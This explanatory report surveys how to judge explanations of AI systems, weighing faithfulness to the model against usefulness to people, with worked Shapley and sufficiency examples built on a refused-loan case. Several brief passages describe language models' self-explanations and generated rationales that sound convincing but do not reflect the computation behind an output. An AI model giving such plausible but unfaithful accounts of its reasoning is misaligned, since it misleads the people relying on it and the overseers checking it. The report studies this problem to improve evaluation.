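# How to judge explanations of AI systems: truth to the model, usefulness to people, and how to test for each

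## What is being judged when an explanation of an AI system is called good?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that develops and tests ways of explaining how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. These models get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces a large set of numbers, and reading them does not show a person why the model gave a particular output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a modern system's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which is extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a usable way.

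People need to know the reasons for a model's output for different purposes. A developer who sees a wrong prediction wants to find the misleading feature and fix it, and a clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the rules and their purpose require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation in certain circumstances.

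These demands do not all have the same source. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, lists four difficulties identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An algorithm may be secret. It may be too complex for a layperson to understand. It may use defensible information and still produce unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. Or people may understand how it works but want to know how its decisions fit with the law or morality. More technical detail would help people who find the algorithm too complex, but would do little for those with legal or moral questions.

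The running example is a refused loan. A bank's model takes in three facts about an applicant: she once defaulted on a loan, her income is low, and her existing debt is high. The bank refuses her application based on the model's output, and she asks why.

### The main kinds of explanation

She could receive several quite different things in reply.

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output, say a large one for the past default and smaller ones for debt and income. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, borrows its formula from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players of a game.
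- A rationale picks out a set of features as the important ones, without numbers: "your past default and your existing debt". Developers often make one by keeping only the top few features of an attribution.
- A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that someone builds to imitate the complex one so that people can inspect it. It may imitate the complex model everywhere or only near one applicant's case.
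- A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. In the original example from Wachter and her co-authors, the bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible.
- A circuit is a small set of a network's internal parts and connections that, according to the researchers who isolate it, produces a given behaviour. If the bank used a neural network, a circuit might be the handful of units that combine default and debt.
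- A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. A bank that had a language model assess the application could simply ask it for reasons, and would get a fluent paragraph back.

### Explanandum, explanans and the relation between them

Dividing explanations into parts makes such different objects easier to compare. *Quod erat demonstrandum?* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) divides an explanation into an explanandum, which is what needs explaining; one or more explanantia (singular: explanans), which are the pieces of information that explain it; and a relationship between the two.

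The vocabulary comes from the philosophy of science, where most of the argument has been about the link between explanans and explanandum. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) describes the aim of a formal account as an "objective relationship" between the two. On some accounts the relationship is logical, so the explanandum follows from the explanans as a conclusion follows from premises. On others the explanans cites earlier conditions and general laws, and so fits the event into a pattern. For machine-learning models, Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, hold that people usually want a causal link, in which the explanans makes a difference to the explanandum. A causal link is harder to establish than an association. The applicant's past default explains her refusal in this sense only if a different entry in that field would have changed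 the output.

The *XAI Handbook* (2021) reserves "explanation" for the process and "explanans" for its output. *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), follows that convention. In this terminology, when a network classifies an image, the classification is the explanandum, the algorithm that produces a heatmap is the explanation, and the heatmap is the explanans. Most authors call the heatmap itself an explanation, and the word has that meaning here.

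Much confusion in the field, according to Freiesleben and König, comes from leaving the explanandum unstated. It might be the model's prediction, the real-world quantity that the model predicts, or some element inside the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how much hangs on the choice between the first two. They compared two versions of the Shapley value, the game-theoretic quantity behind SHAP. The interventional version breaks the statistical ties between the features whose values it fixes and the rest. For a linear model with weight $\beta_i$ on feature $i$, whose value is $x_i$ and whose average is $\mu_i$, it gives the attribution

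$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

so a feature with zero weight gets zero credit. The observational version keeps the ties, and credit leaks to any feature that correlates with the ones the model uses. In a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, body mass index received credit under the observational version although it was not an input at all.

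For the loan applicant, that is an error. An attribution that credits her postcode because people in her area default more often may describe borrowers fairly, but it gives a false account of her refusal, since the model never receives her postcode. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. They also took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. There, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist wants all of a group of correlated genes listed for further testing, whichever of them a particular model happened to use.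 So the same attribution can be a good explanation of the world and a bad explanation of the model.

The purpose of an explanation determines what it must explain, so people can disagree about what makes a good explanation even when they are discussing the same model. Suppose the bank's model also used age, and the applicant learns that she would have got the loan had she been younger. This is very informative if she wants to know whether she has grounds to contest the decision, but useless if she wants to know how to get a loan, because she cannot become younger. Freiesleben and König use this case to argue against the search for one best explanation technique. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) add that different people can tolerate different kinds of error. A loan applicant needs a list of factors without false positives, since she will act on what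 is in it. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions can weed out false positives and is much more concerned about factors missing from the list.

### Truth to the model and effect on people

Even once it is settled what is being explained, "good" remains ambiguous. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish two broad, "complementary" perspectives for defining quality criteria, the epistemological and the psychological (or cognitive), and they call for clear inventories, verification criteria and validation methods. From here on, this report calls a criterion epistemological if it concerns how well an explanation represents the model, and psychological if it concerns what the explanation does for the people who receive it.

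Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that an explanation's accuracy can be evaluated independently of how well it helps people understand. For example, physics teachers start with Newton and leave relativity and quantum mechanics for later. Students understand more this way, even though Newton's physics does not accurately describe the structure of the world. One can also require an explanation to be accurate, but that is an additional requirement.

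The best-known terms for this divide are faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a system with an extra component that writes explanations and is trained on human-written ones. Its output will sound right, but nothing ties it to what the model did. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction for current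 language models, whose explanations can be fluent, coherent and persuasive but still miss the computations that influenced the answer.

The loan case shows why the two are easy to confuse. A past default is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so a letter that cites one will convince nearly everyone, even if the refusal was actually based on debt. Freiesleben and König would call such a letter a justification, because it gives good reasons for the decision, while an explanation gives the actual ones. Explanations that look wrong can also be hard to judge. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when a heatmap highlights an odd part of an image, a viewer cannot tell whether the model used the wrong evidence or the heatmap method misrepresented a sound model.

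Plausibility is only one psychological criterion, and a weak one. The applicant may find the letter convincing and still be unable to predict what the bank will decide if she pays off half her debt and applies again.

The literature also uses its terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions and found the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity. For example, what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg found faithfulness, or roughly the same idea, called accountability, trustworthiness and descriptive accuracy. Completeness is used the least consistently. Shanklin and colleagues note that some papers use both "completeness" and "fidelity" as synonyms for faithfulness. Two of the reviews that Dembinsky and colleagues list divide fidelity into completeness and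 soundness. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats completeness and fidelity as separate, so leaving out detail lowers completeness but not fidelity, as long as what remains is accurate.

This report distinguishes faithfulness from completeness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, whether a given author calls it "faithfulness", "fidelity" or "correctness". Completeness is how much of what drives the output the explanation covers. If all three facts drove the refusal, a letter that mentions only the default and the debt is incomplete but can still be faithful, while a letter that gives the postcode as the reason is unfaithful.

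### Verification, validation and four questions

Cabitza and colleagues call for verification criteria and validation methods. Verification and validation have settled meanings in software engineering. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* credits the computer scientist Barry Boehm with the usual formulation, in which verification asks "Am I building the product right?" and validation asks "Am I building the right product?" In Boehm's formal definitions from 1984, reproduced in UC Irvine course slides, verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the phase before, and validation evaluates whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. The informal validation question is broader than the formal definition, because software can comply with requirements that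 are themselves wrong. NASA takes this broader view in its guidance, advising engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product for "our users and other stakeholders". In this broader sense, verifying an explanation means checking that it meets a stated requirement, and validating it means checking that meeting the requirement achieves the explanation's purpose.

XAI papers do not reliably distinguish verification from validation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, puts under "validation" both user studies on real tasks and synthetic measures such as the depth and width of a decision tree. To an engineer, checking a tree against a maximum depth would be verification. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) does apply the engineering discipline directly. It breaks an interpretability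 requirement down into requirements about provenance, the record of where data and models came from, and uses those to verify the original requirement.

Pairing each of the two perspectives with each of the two activities gives four questions. This report uses these pairings to keep different kinds of evidence separate, but they are not a published standard.

| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
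| Epistemological | Does the explanation reach a stated faithfulness requirement? | Does that requirement track what drives the model? |
| Psychological | Does the explanation have the stated features of a readable explanation? | Do its intended users understand and decide better? |

For the refused applicant, a faithfulness requirement might be that deleting the facts cited in her letter must shift the model's output by some minimum amount. Anyone with access to the model can run that test, but the bank must choose the amount, and the literature offers little help. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed fifteen surveys, extracted eleven measurable criteria, and found no threshold for an acceptable level of quality. Without a threshold, an evaluator can compare two methods but can't tell whether either is good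 enough.

It is harder to decide whether the deletion test is the right test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An explanation can therefore meet the requirement the bank chose and do badly on another that looks just as reasonable. They conclude that each choice of measure needs its own justification, based on what the explanation is supposed to convey, the institution that uses it and the values at stake.

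On the psychological side, the bank can check that the letter follows a style sheet, for example by giving no more than three reasons, in plain words, with the most important one first. This too is verification, and it is easy to stop there. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements engineering at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, found that participants in discussions meant to validate explainability requirements often focused on whether the wording was clear, not on whether explanations helped users to understand or decide. This was partly because vague requirements from earlier stages left them with nothing measurable to test.

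*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the first three answers could all be satisfactory but the fourth is not. A bank refuses a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. The counterfactual is correct, since the model does approve an applicant with exactly those values, and the letter is short and clear. She works out that if she earns $55,000 she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a higher income and a balance above $14,000 cannot hurt her, and that being two years older makes no difference. She would be right if the model had a smooth, simple boundary between approval and refusal. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees, can have a jagged boundary, so either assumption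 may be wrong, and she may save for two years and be refused again. She cannot find out from the letter which kind of model the bank uses.

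## Must a good explanation be true of the model?

The strictest epistemological criterion for an explanation is truth. Its best-known defender was the philosopher Carl Hempel, whose 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim made explanation a central topic in the philosophy of science. Earlier thinkers such as Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem had judged physical theories by how well they described phenomena, not how well they explained them, according to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024).

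For Hempel, an explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises include at least one general law and some statements of particular fact, the statement to be explained follows logically from them, and all of these statements must be true. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* gives the usual reason for requiring truth, which is that Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory would otherwise count as real explanations. Hempel left understanding out of the definition. He regarded it as a by-product that psychologists could study once philosophers had worked out what an explanation is. On this view, the bank's letter can explain the refusal even if the applicant does not understand any of it.

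True premises and valid logic are not enough for a good explanation, however. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) repeats a standard counterexample. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. The same problem arises with the loan model. Suppose it refuses people with the applicant's income and debt only if they have defaulted before. Then anyone who knows her income, her debt and the refusal can deduce that she once defaulted. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the refusal does not explain why she defaulted.

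### Laws, causes, mechanisms and interventions

Problems like this led later philosophers to put causes at the centre of explanation. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) worked out what explaining a neural network would require under four philosophical accounts of explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, trained on 41,479 images, that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density.

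- Hempel's deductive account requires laws and facts. The explanation lists every weight in the network (the numbers set by training), the values of the image's pixels, and the rule that the most probable class becomes the output. The classification follows by calculation.
- Hempel's statistical account requires statistical laws that make the explanandum probable. Erasmus and his co-authors treat the training procedure as the laws and the training data as the facts. What these explain is the network's accuracy, not any single classification.
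- Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account requires the causal processes behind an event and the points where they interact. In the network, these are the passage of the image through the layers and the signals between nodes.
- The "new mechanist" account requires the parts of a system and the activities by which they regularly produce the phenomenon, with no gaps. The parts here are nodes and layers, and their activity is signalling.

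Erasmus and colleagues conclude that networks are already explainable, in the same way as any other scientific phenomenon. They argue that making an explanation more complex does not stop it from being an explanation, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. For example, a deduction with ten million premises is still a deduction. Added complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people understand better.

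Erasmus and his co-authors set aside a fifth account, James Woodward's interventionism, on which an explanation shows how the thing being explained would change if someone changed the factors that explain it. An explanation of a network would have to show which changes to an input or an internal part would alter the output. They object that Woodward wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they see as a matter of quality. Of the five accounts, though, his is the closest to what XAI researchers do when they alter an input and run the model again.

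Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim of Erasmus and his co-authors is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown. It is false if it means that someone can always write down a true account. He then goes through the accounts one by one:

- Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of one network's weights is a long conjunction of particular facts. Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network instantiates a law.
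- The statistical version only says that the network is reliable. That a good cat detector usually detects cats does not explain how it classified this picture.
- The causal versions rest on an analogy, because the "signals" are numbers in a calculation. The hardware does have real causes, but no one can match them to the mathematical steps.

Páez's point about laws seems right, and it means Hempel's account does not fit networks without changes, but it does not show a true account is impossible. Páez also argues that no one can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would perform equally well. That is a problem for an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs, but the bank can open the file and read the weights. In his earlier paper he adds that networks are stochastic, citing randomness in data selection, training and evaluation, but in the later one he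 accepts that a trained model does not behave stochastically.

The objection about causes depends on what counts as a part. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats neurons as mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, though he admits that the matter needs more discussion. He also argues that listing nodes is not enough, and that researchers must break the system into functions (decomposition), show which part performs each one (localisation) and, optionally, combine the results in a working model (recomposition). His example is a study by Cammarata and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI of the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons of its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections from simple filters to line detectors to curve detectors. They then set out to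 build the same algorithm from scratch in a new network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise urge AI researchers to borrow discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover how a whole system is organised.

Anyone who has a model can give a true explanation of any output by recording the network's complete computation on the input that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output, but it is nearly useless to a person, so the harder question is whether an explanation can be both true and short.

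### Why a simpler explanation might have to be wrong

In a 2019 passage quoted by Páez, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". Let $f$ be the bank's model and $g$ a simpler model that the bank offers as an explanation. If $g$ were completely faithful to what $f$ computes, the bank could use $g$ instead of $f$. If the bank still needs $f$, then $g$ must differ from $f$ somewhere, and the explanation is false there. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tension. The full model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, but no one could understand it, and an explanation that people can understand is only approximately correct.

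Schuster and Boge take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard a way to state this as a minimisation problem. In symbols, one looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$d(f,g) + \lambda\, s(g),$$

where $d$ measures how far $g$ departs from the model, $s$ is the size of $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity matters. A developer hunting for a bug wants a small $\lambda$ and will put up with a long explanation. A user deciding whether to trust one prediction would generally want a larger one.

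Rudin's argument works against a surrogate model presented as matching the original everywhere, but not against explanations with a narrower scope. "The bank would have accepted you with an income of £45,000" is true if the model accepts that input, even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. A surrogate that is wrong in places can also come with a true statement of its limits, for example that it gives the same answer as the model for 95 of every 100 past applicants.

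In another respect, the argument overstates what surrogates can explain. Two models can give the same outputs by different calculations, so even a surrogate that matched all of the model's decisions might not describe how the model reaches them.

### Relaxing the truth requirement, or avoiding the need for it

Páez responds to the difficulty by giving up the truth requirement and aiming at understanding. He compares surrogate models to a subway map, which gets the distances wrong but must get the lines, stations and intersections right. He calls such a representation "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A surrogate must fit the original model well enough, come with enough information about its limits, and be understandable to its intended users. People show they understand a system by what they can do with it, such as saying what would have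 happened in other circumstances, repairing it or exploiting it.

This answer still has to exclude falsehoods that are useful by accident. Suppose a surrogate predicts the bank's refusals from postcodes, because past defaulters cluster in certain areas. A loan officer could use it to anticipate most decisions, but an applicant who moved house because of it would gain nothing. Páez can reject this surrogate because it gives a wrong answer to a what-if question. But the answer is wrong because it is false of the model, so rejecting the surrogate relies on part of the truth requirement. Páez resists this step, arguing that many counterfactual claims are impossible to verify. That worry is serious for claims about the climate or the economy, but much less serious for a loan model, since the bank can change one entry and run the model again.

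In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh place the philosopher Will Fleisher among the optimists, with Páez. Fleisher treats simplified explanations as idealisations like those scientists use. His main example is LIME, a method that explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The model being explained does not compute a linear function, so the linear model misdescribes it. The ideal gas law also misdescribes gases, because it treats their molecules as if they did not attract one another, but students still learn something real about gases from it. On Fleisher's view, a good idealisation makes a system simple enough to grasp, signals which factors make no difference, and hides some causal patterns so that others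 stand out.

A critic can reply that only the true parts of an idealisation add to understanding, while the false parts make it easier to handle. Either way, evaluators need to know which parts of an explanation its makers intend as true. Because anyone can produce a simple false model, Fleisher also requires empirical success to distinguish idealisation from plain distortion. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also tries to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations, and points out that science has not historically demanded strict truth. Knoks and Raleigh agree that simplified explanations can give some genuine understanding, but they see a special difficulty with networks. A physicist chooses what to leave out of a model and has a reasonable idea of when it will matter. Someone explaining a network does not know how it transforms the input, and so cannot easily tell when a simplification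 has gone too far.

Rudin concluded that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use models they can read directly. This removes the gap between explanation and model, but only if people can read the model. Páez cites the point that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact network. And if the bank's letter gives only a few of the rules, its selection could again mislead.

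Other sceptics rely on performance. Knoks and Raleigh summarise an argument by Babic and colleagues that XAI methods give doctors only "ersatz understanding", and that regulators should require reliable results instead. Durán and Jongsma base trust in medical AI on verification, robustness analysis, a record of past use, and expert knowledge. Both approaches have to rule out misplaced confidence on new kinds of cases. According to Knoks and Raleigh, this risk seems small for standardised scans of a single organ and much greater where inputs vary widely. A good record also doesn't give the refused applicant the reasons her lender owes her.

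The most defensible of these positions seems to be a narrower truth requirement. An explanation can be incomplete, but whatever it asserts about the model should be true within limits the recipient knows. For instance, a bank can use a surrogate that is wrong about unusual applicants, as long as it tells the recipient so.

### True of the model, false of the world

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that had learned a spurious pattern: it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "It classified this as a wolf because of the snow" is a true explanation of the output, even though snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. A reviewer who rejected the explanation for that reason would discard evidence that the classifier is faulty.

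In earlier work that Knoks and Raleigh describe, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. Without that evidence, a model shows only how the phenomenon could come about. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house because of who their neighbours are, has some empirical support for the link. Sullivan thinks that a network for detecting melanoma can improve people's understanding of how to classify moles, but that a network that classified people's sexual orientation from their appearance cannot improve their understanding of how appearance and orientation are related.

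Knoks and Raleigh add a problem specific to networks. Schelling labelled the parts of his model when he built it, but no one knows at first what the internal parts of a trained network represent, so no one can check them against the world. An economist who wanted to learn from the bank's model why people default would therefore need evidence both that the explanation is true of the model and that the model is right about borrowers. The refused applicant needs only the first to learn why the bank turned her down, but whether the model is right about borrowers matters if she wants to argue that the decision was unsound.

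### Explanatory virtues

Truth is hard to check directly, and several explanations may fit the same evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an example from mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid.

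In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. They also hold that an explanation in this field must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false.

To choose between explanations that pass, they look to explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. These differ from explanatory values, the properties that researchers prize in practice. A field can value the wrong things, and they want researchers to bring their values into line with the virtues. They give each virtue a formal definition, where $E$ is the explanation and $x_T$ the observations that researchers used to build it:

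- Accuracy is $P(x_T \mid E)$, the probability that the explanation gives to those observations. Fruitfulness is the same quantity for observations that researchers did not have at the time.
- Co-explanation measures how much better the explanation accounts for the observations together than one at a time:

$$\log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}.$$

- An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of $\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity. In other words, no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

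The last of these guards against patching an explanation with exceptions. An analyst who says the bank's model refuses people because of debt, and then adds an exception after each surprising decision, can fit every past case without learning much about the model. Other virtues on the list include consistency, simplicity and appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi scored four methods of explaining or evaluating networks against their list to find out what researchers value. They concluded that current methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification (the theoretical counterpart of co-explanation) and general laws. The scores are their own judgements of what the methods reward, so they are indirect evidence of what researchers value.

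Simplicity is the hardest virtue to justify. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that it can be evidence of truth, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank it among the three most important virtues, with fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They say that good explanations should uncover the compressed structure that networks develop as they learn to generalise. But their own straightforward explanation is a problem for this view, because it is certainly true and does badly on simplicity. When they call it a poor explanation because it is not "concise or illuminating", they are asking for something that people can use, which is a psychological criterion. People also tend to like simple explanations, but this is not evidence that such explanations are true.

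Simplicity can also mean different things. One can count the entities an explanation mentions, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. For example, sparse autoencoders re-describe a network's internal activity in terms of a few active features. Researchers usually treat a description with fewer active features as simpler, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring simplicity by description length instead helped stop the method from splitting features unnecessarily.

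The most promising link between simplicity and truth comes from compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy at a task. Running the network on every input always gives a tight bound, but the proof is very long. Gross and colleagues (2024) found that explanations faithful to the mechanism gave tighter bounds and shorter proofs. A short proof is therefore evidence that the explanation is true of the model, but only if the bound is also tight. As of 2025, however, researchers did not know how to get informative bounds for much larger networks. Where no such proof is available, simplicity can only decide between explanations that fit the model equally well.

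### Agreement between methods

Researchers can also compare the results of different explanation methods. If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The biologist Richard Levins expressed this idea as "truth is the intersection of independent lies", and Schuster and Boge apply it to XAI as "explanatory robustness". Methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same model or decision, within a tolerance that depends on the context. They should also give different explanations for different models or decisions, because explanations that are always the same do not reflect the model.

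The two versions of the Shapley value that Chen and colleagues compared disagree because they are used to answer different questions, so their disagreement does not show that either contains an error. But methods often disagree even where a comparison is reasonable. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely gave matching explanations.

The main objection is that methods can agree and all be wrong. Schuster and Boge accept this, so they require each method to be robust on its own before anyone compares it with others, meaning that it must explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Popular methods have failed both requirements. Several kinds of heatmap, or saliency map, looked very similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights. Rudin showed a case in which nearly identical maps accompanied two very different predictions. In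 another study, adding a constant shift to the input changed the maps even though the network's predictions stayed the same.

Methods that pass may still share a flaw. SHAP and LIME both typically work by altering inputs and observing how the model responds, and both can create applicants who could not exist, such as someone with no income and a huge mortgage. If the bank's model behaves oddly on such cases, both methods may consistently credit the same wrong feature. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the explanation is correct, because Levins's argument depends on the methods having independent errors. Schuster and Boge say that consistency does not guarantee correctness. The studies they cite show that failing these tests is a reason for distrust. They call for benchmark studies, in which researchers already know the correct explanation, to find out how well passing the tests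 predicts correctness.

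## How can an explanation in terms of inputs be checked against the model?

Methods that share a flaw can agree on a wrong explanation, so evaluators also have to compare explanations with the model. For a feature attribution or a rationale, they usually change the input, run the model again, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

Suppose the bank tests the refusal like this. It picks an approved applicant as a reference, who has never defaulted, earns more and owes less. It then makes up applications in which some of the three facts are the refused applicant's and the others are the reference applicant's. The model gives each application a refusal score from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.65. With invented figures, the results might be:

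| Facts that keep the refused applicant's values | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Approve |
| Default | 0.6 | Approve |
| Income | 0.1 | Approve |
| Debt | 0.1 | Approve |
| Default and income | 0.7 | Refuse |
| Default and debt | 0.6 | Approve |
| Income and debt | 0.9 | Refuse |
| All three | 1.0 | Refuse |

Low income and high debt each add little alone, but together they bring the score to 0.9. The default alone brings it to 0.6, but adds only 0.1 when the other two facts are present. Because the facts interact, which one mattered most depends on how their effects are measured.

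### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its original output on input $x$, and let $R$ be a rationale. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only the features in $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features removed. Then

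$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the named features alone nearly reproduce the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them changes the output substantially.

For the rationale "default", sufficiency is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and comprehensiveness is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. For "income", they are 0.9 and 0.4. "Default" is therefore better on sufficiency and "income" on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the default alone gives the highest score, while changing income lowers the original score the most.

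Both measures are based on the size of the change in the score and don't take the bank's threshold into account. "Default" has the best sufficiency of any single fact, yet someone with this default and the reference applicant's income and debt would score 0.6 and get the loan. The letter that cites "your past default and your existing debt" has a comprehensiveness of 0.9, which no other pair of facts beats. But it leaves out income, the only fact that would reverse the refusal if changed alone.

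To score attributions in the same way, DeYoung and colleagues turn them into rationales by taking the highest-ranked words. The result depends on how many words they take, so they also average the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They score random rankings as a baseline.

For a model that classified film reviews, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for a random ranking. Ranking words by attention weights, which a network uses to combine parts of its input, gave a drop of 0.129. But the attention ranking agreed better than LIME's with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, with 0.259 for random rankings). Agreement with human judgement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but an evaluator who relied on it here would have chosen the ranking with less effect on the model.

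### Shapley values and infidelity

The numbers in an attribution make a more detailed claim than a rationale does. The Shapley value is the average amount that a feature adds to the score over every order in which one could add the features. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

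Three facts can be added in six orders. The default comes first in two of them and adds 0.6 each time. It adds 0.6 when it follows income alone, 0.5 when it follows debt alone, and 0.1 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average over the six orders is 2.5 / 6 = 0.417. The same steps give 1.9 / 6 = 0.317 for income and 1.6 / 6 = 0.267 for debt. The three averages add up to 1.0, the whole difference between the refused applicant and the reference.

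| Fact | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Shapley value | Result of replacing only this fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.9, refuse |
| Income | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.6, approve |
| Debt | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.267 | 0.7, refuse |

The Shapley values correctly divide the difference under this averaging rule. But an applicant who concluded that she should fix the input with the largest Shapley value would be wrong, because clearing the default from her record would leave her at 0.9.

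One way to test the numbers themselves is to treat them as predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is a change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The term $I^{\top}\phi$ is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the fall that the model actually shows. Infidelity is the average squared error, so lower is better.

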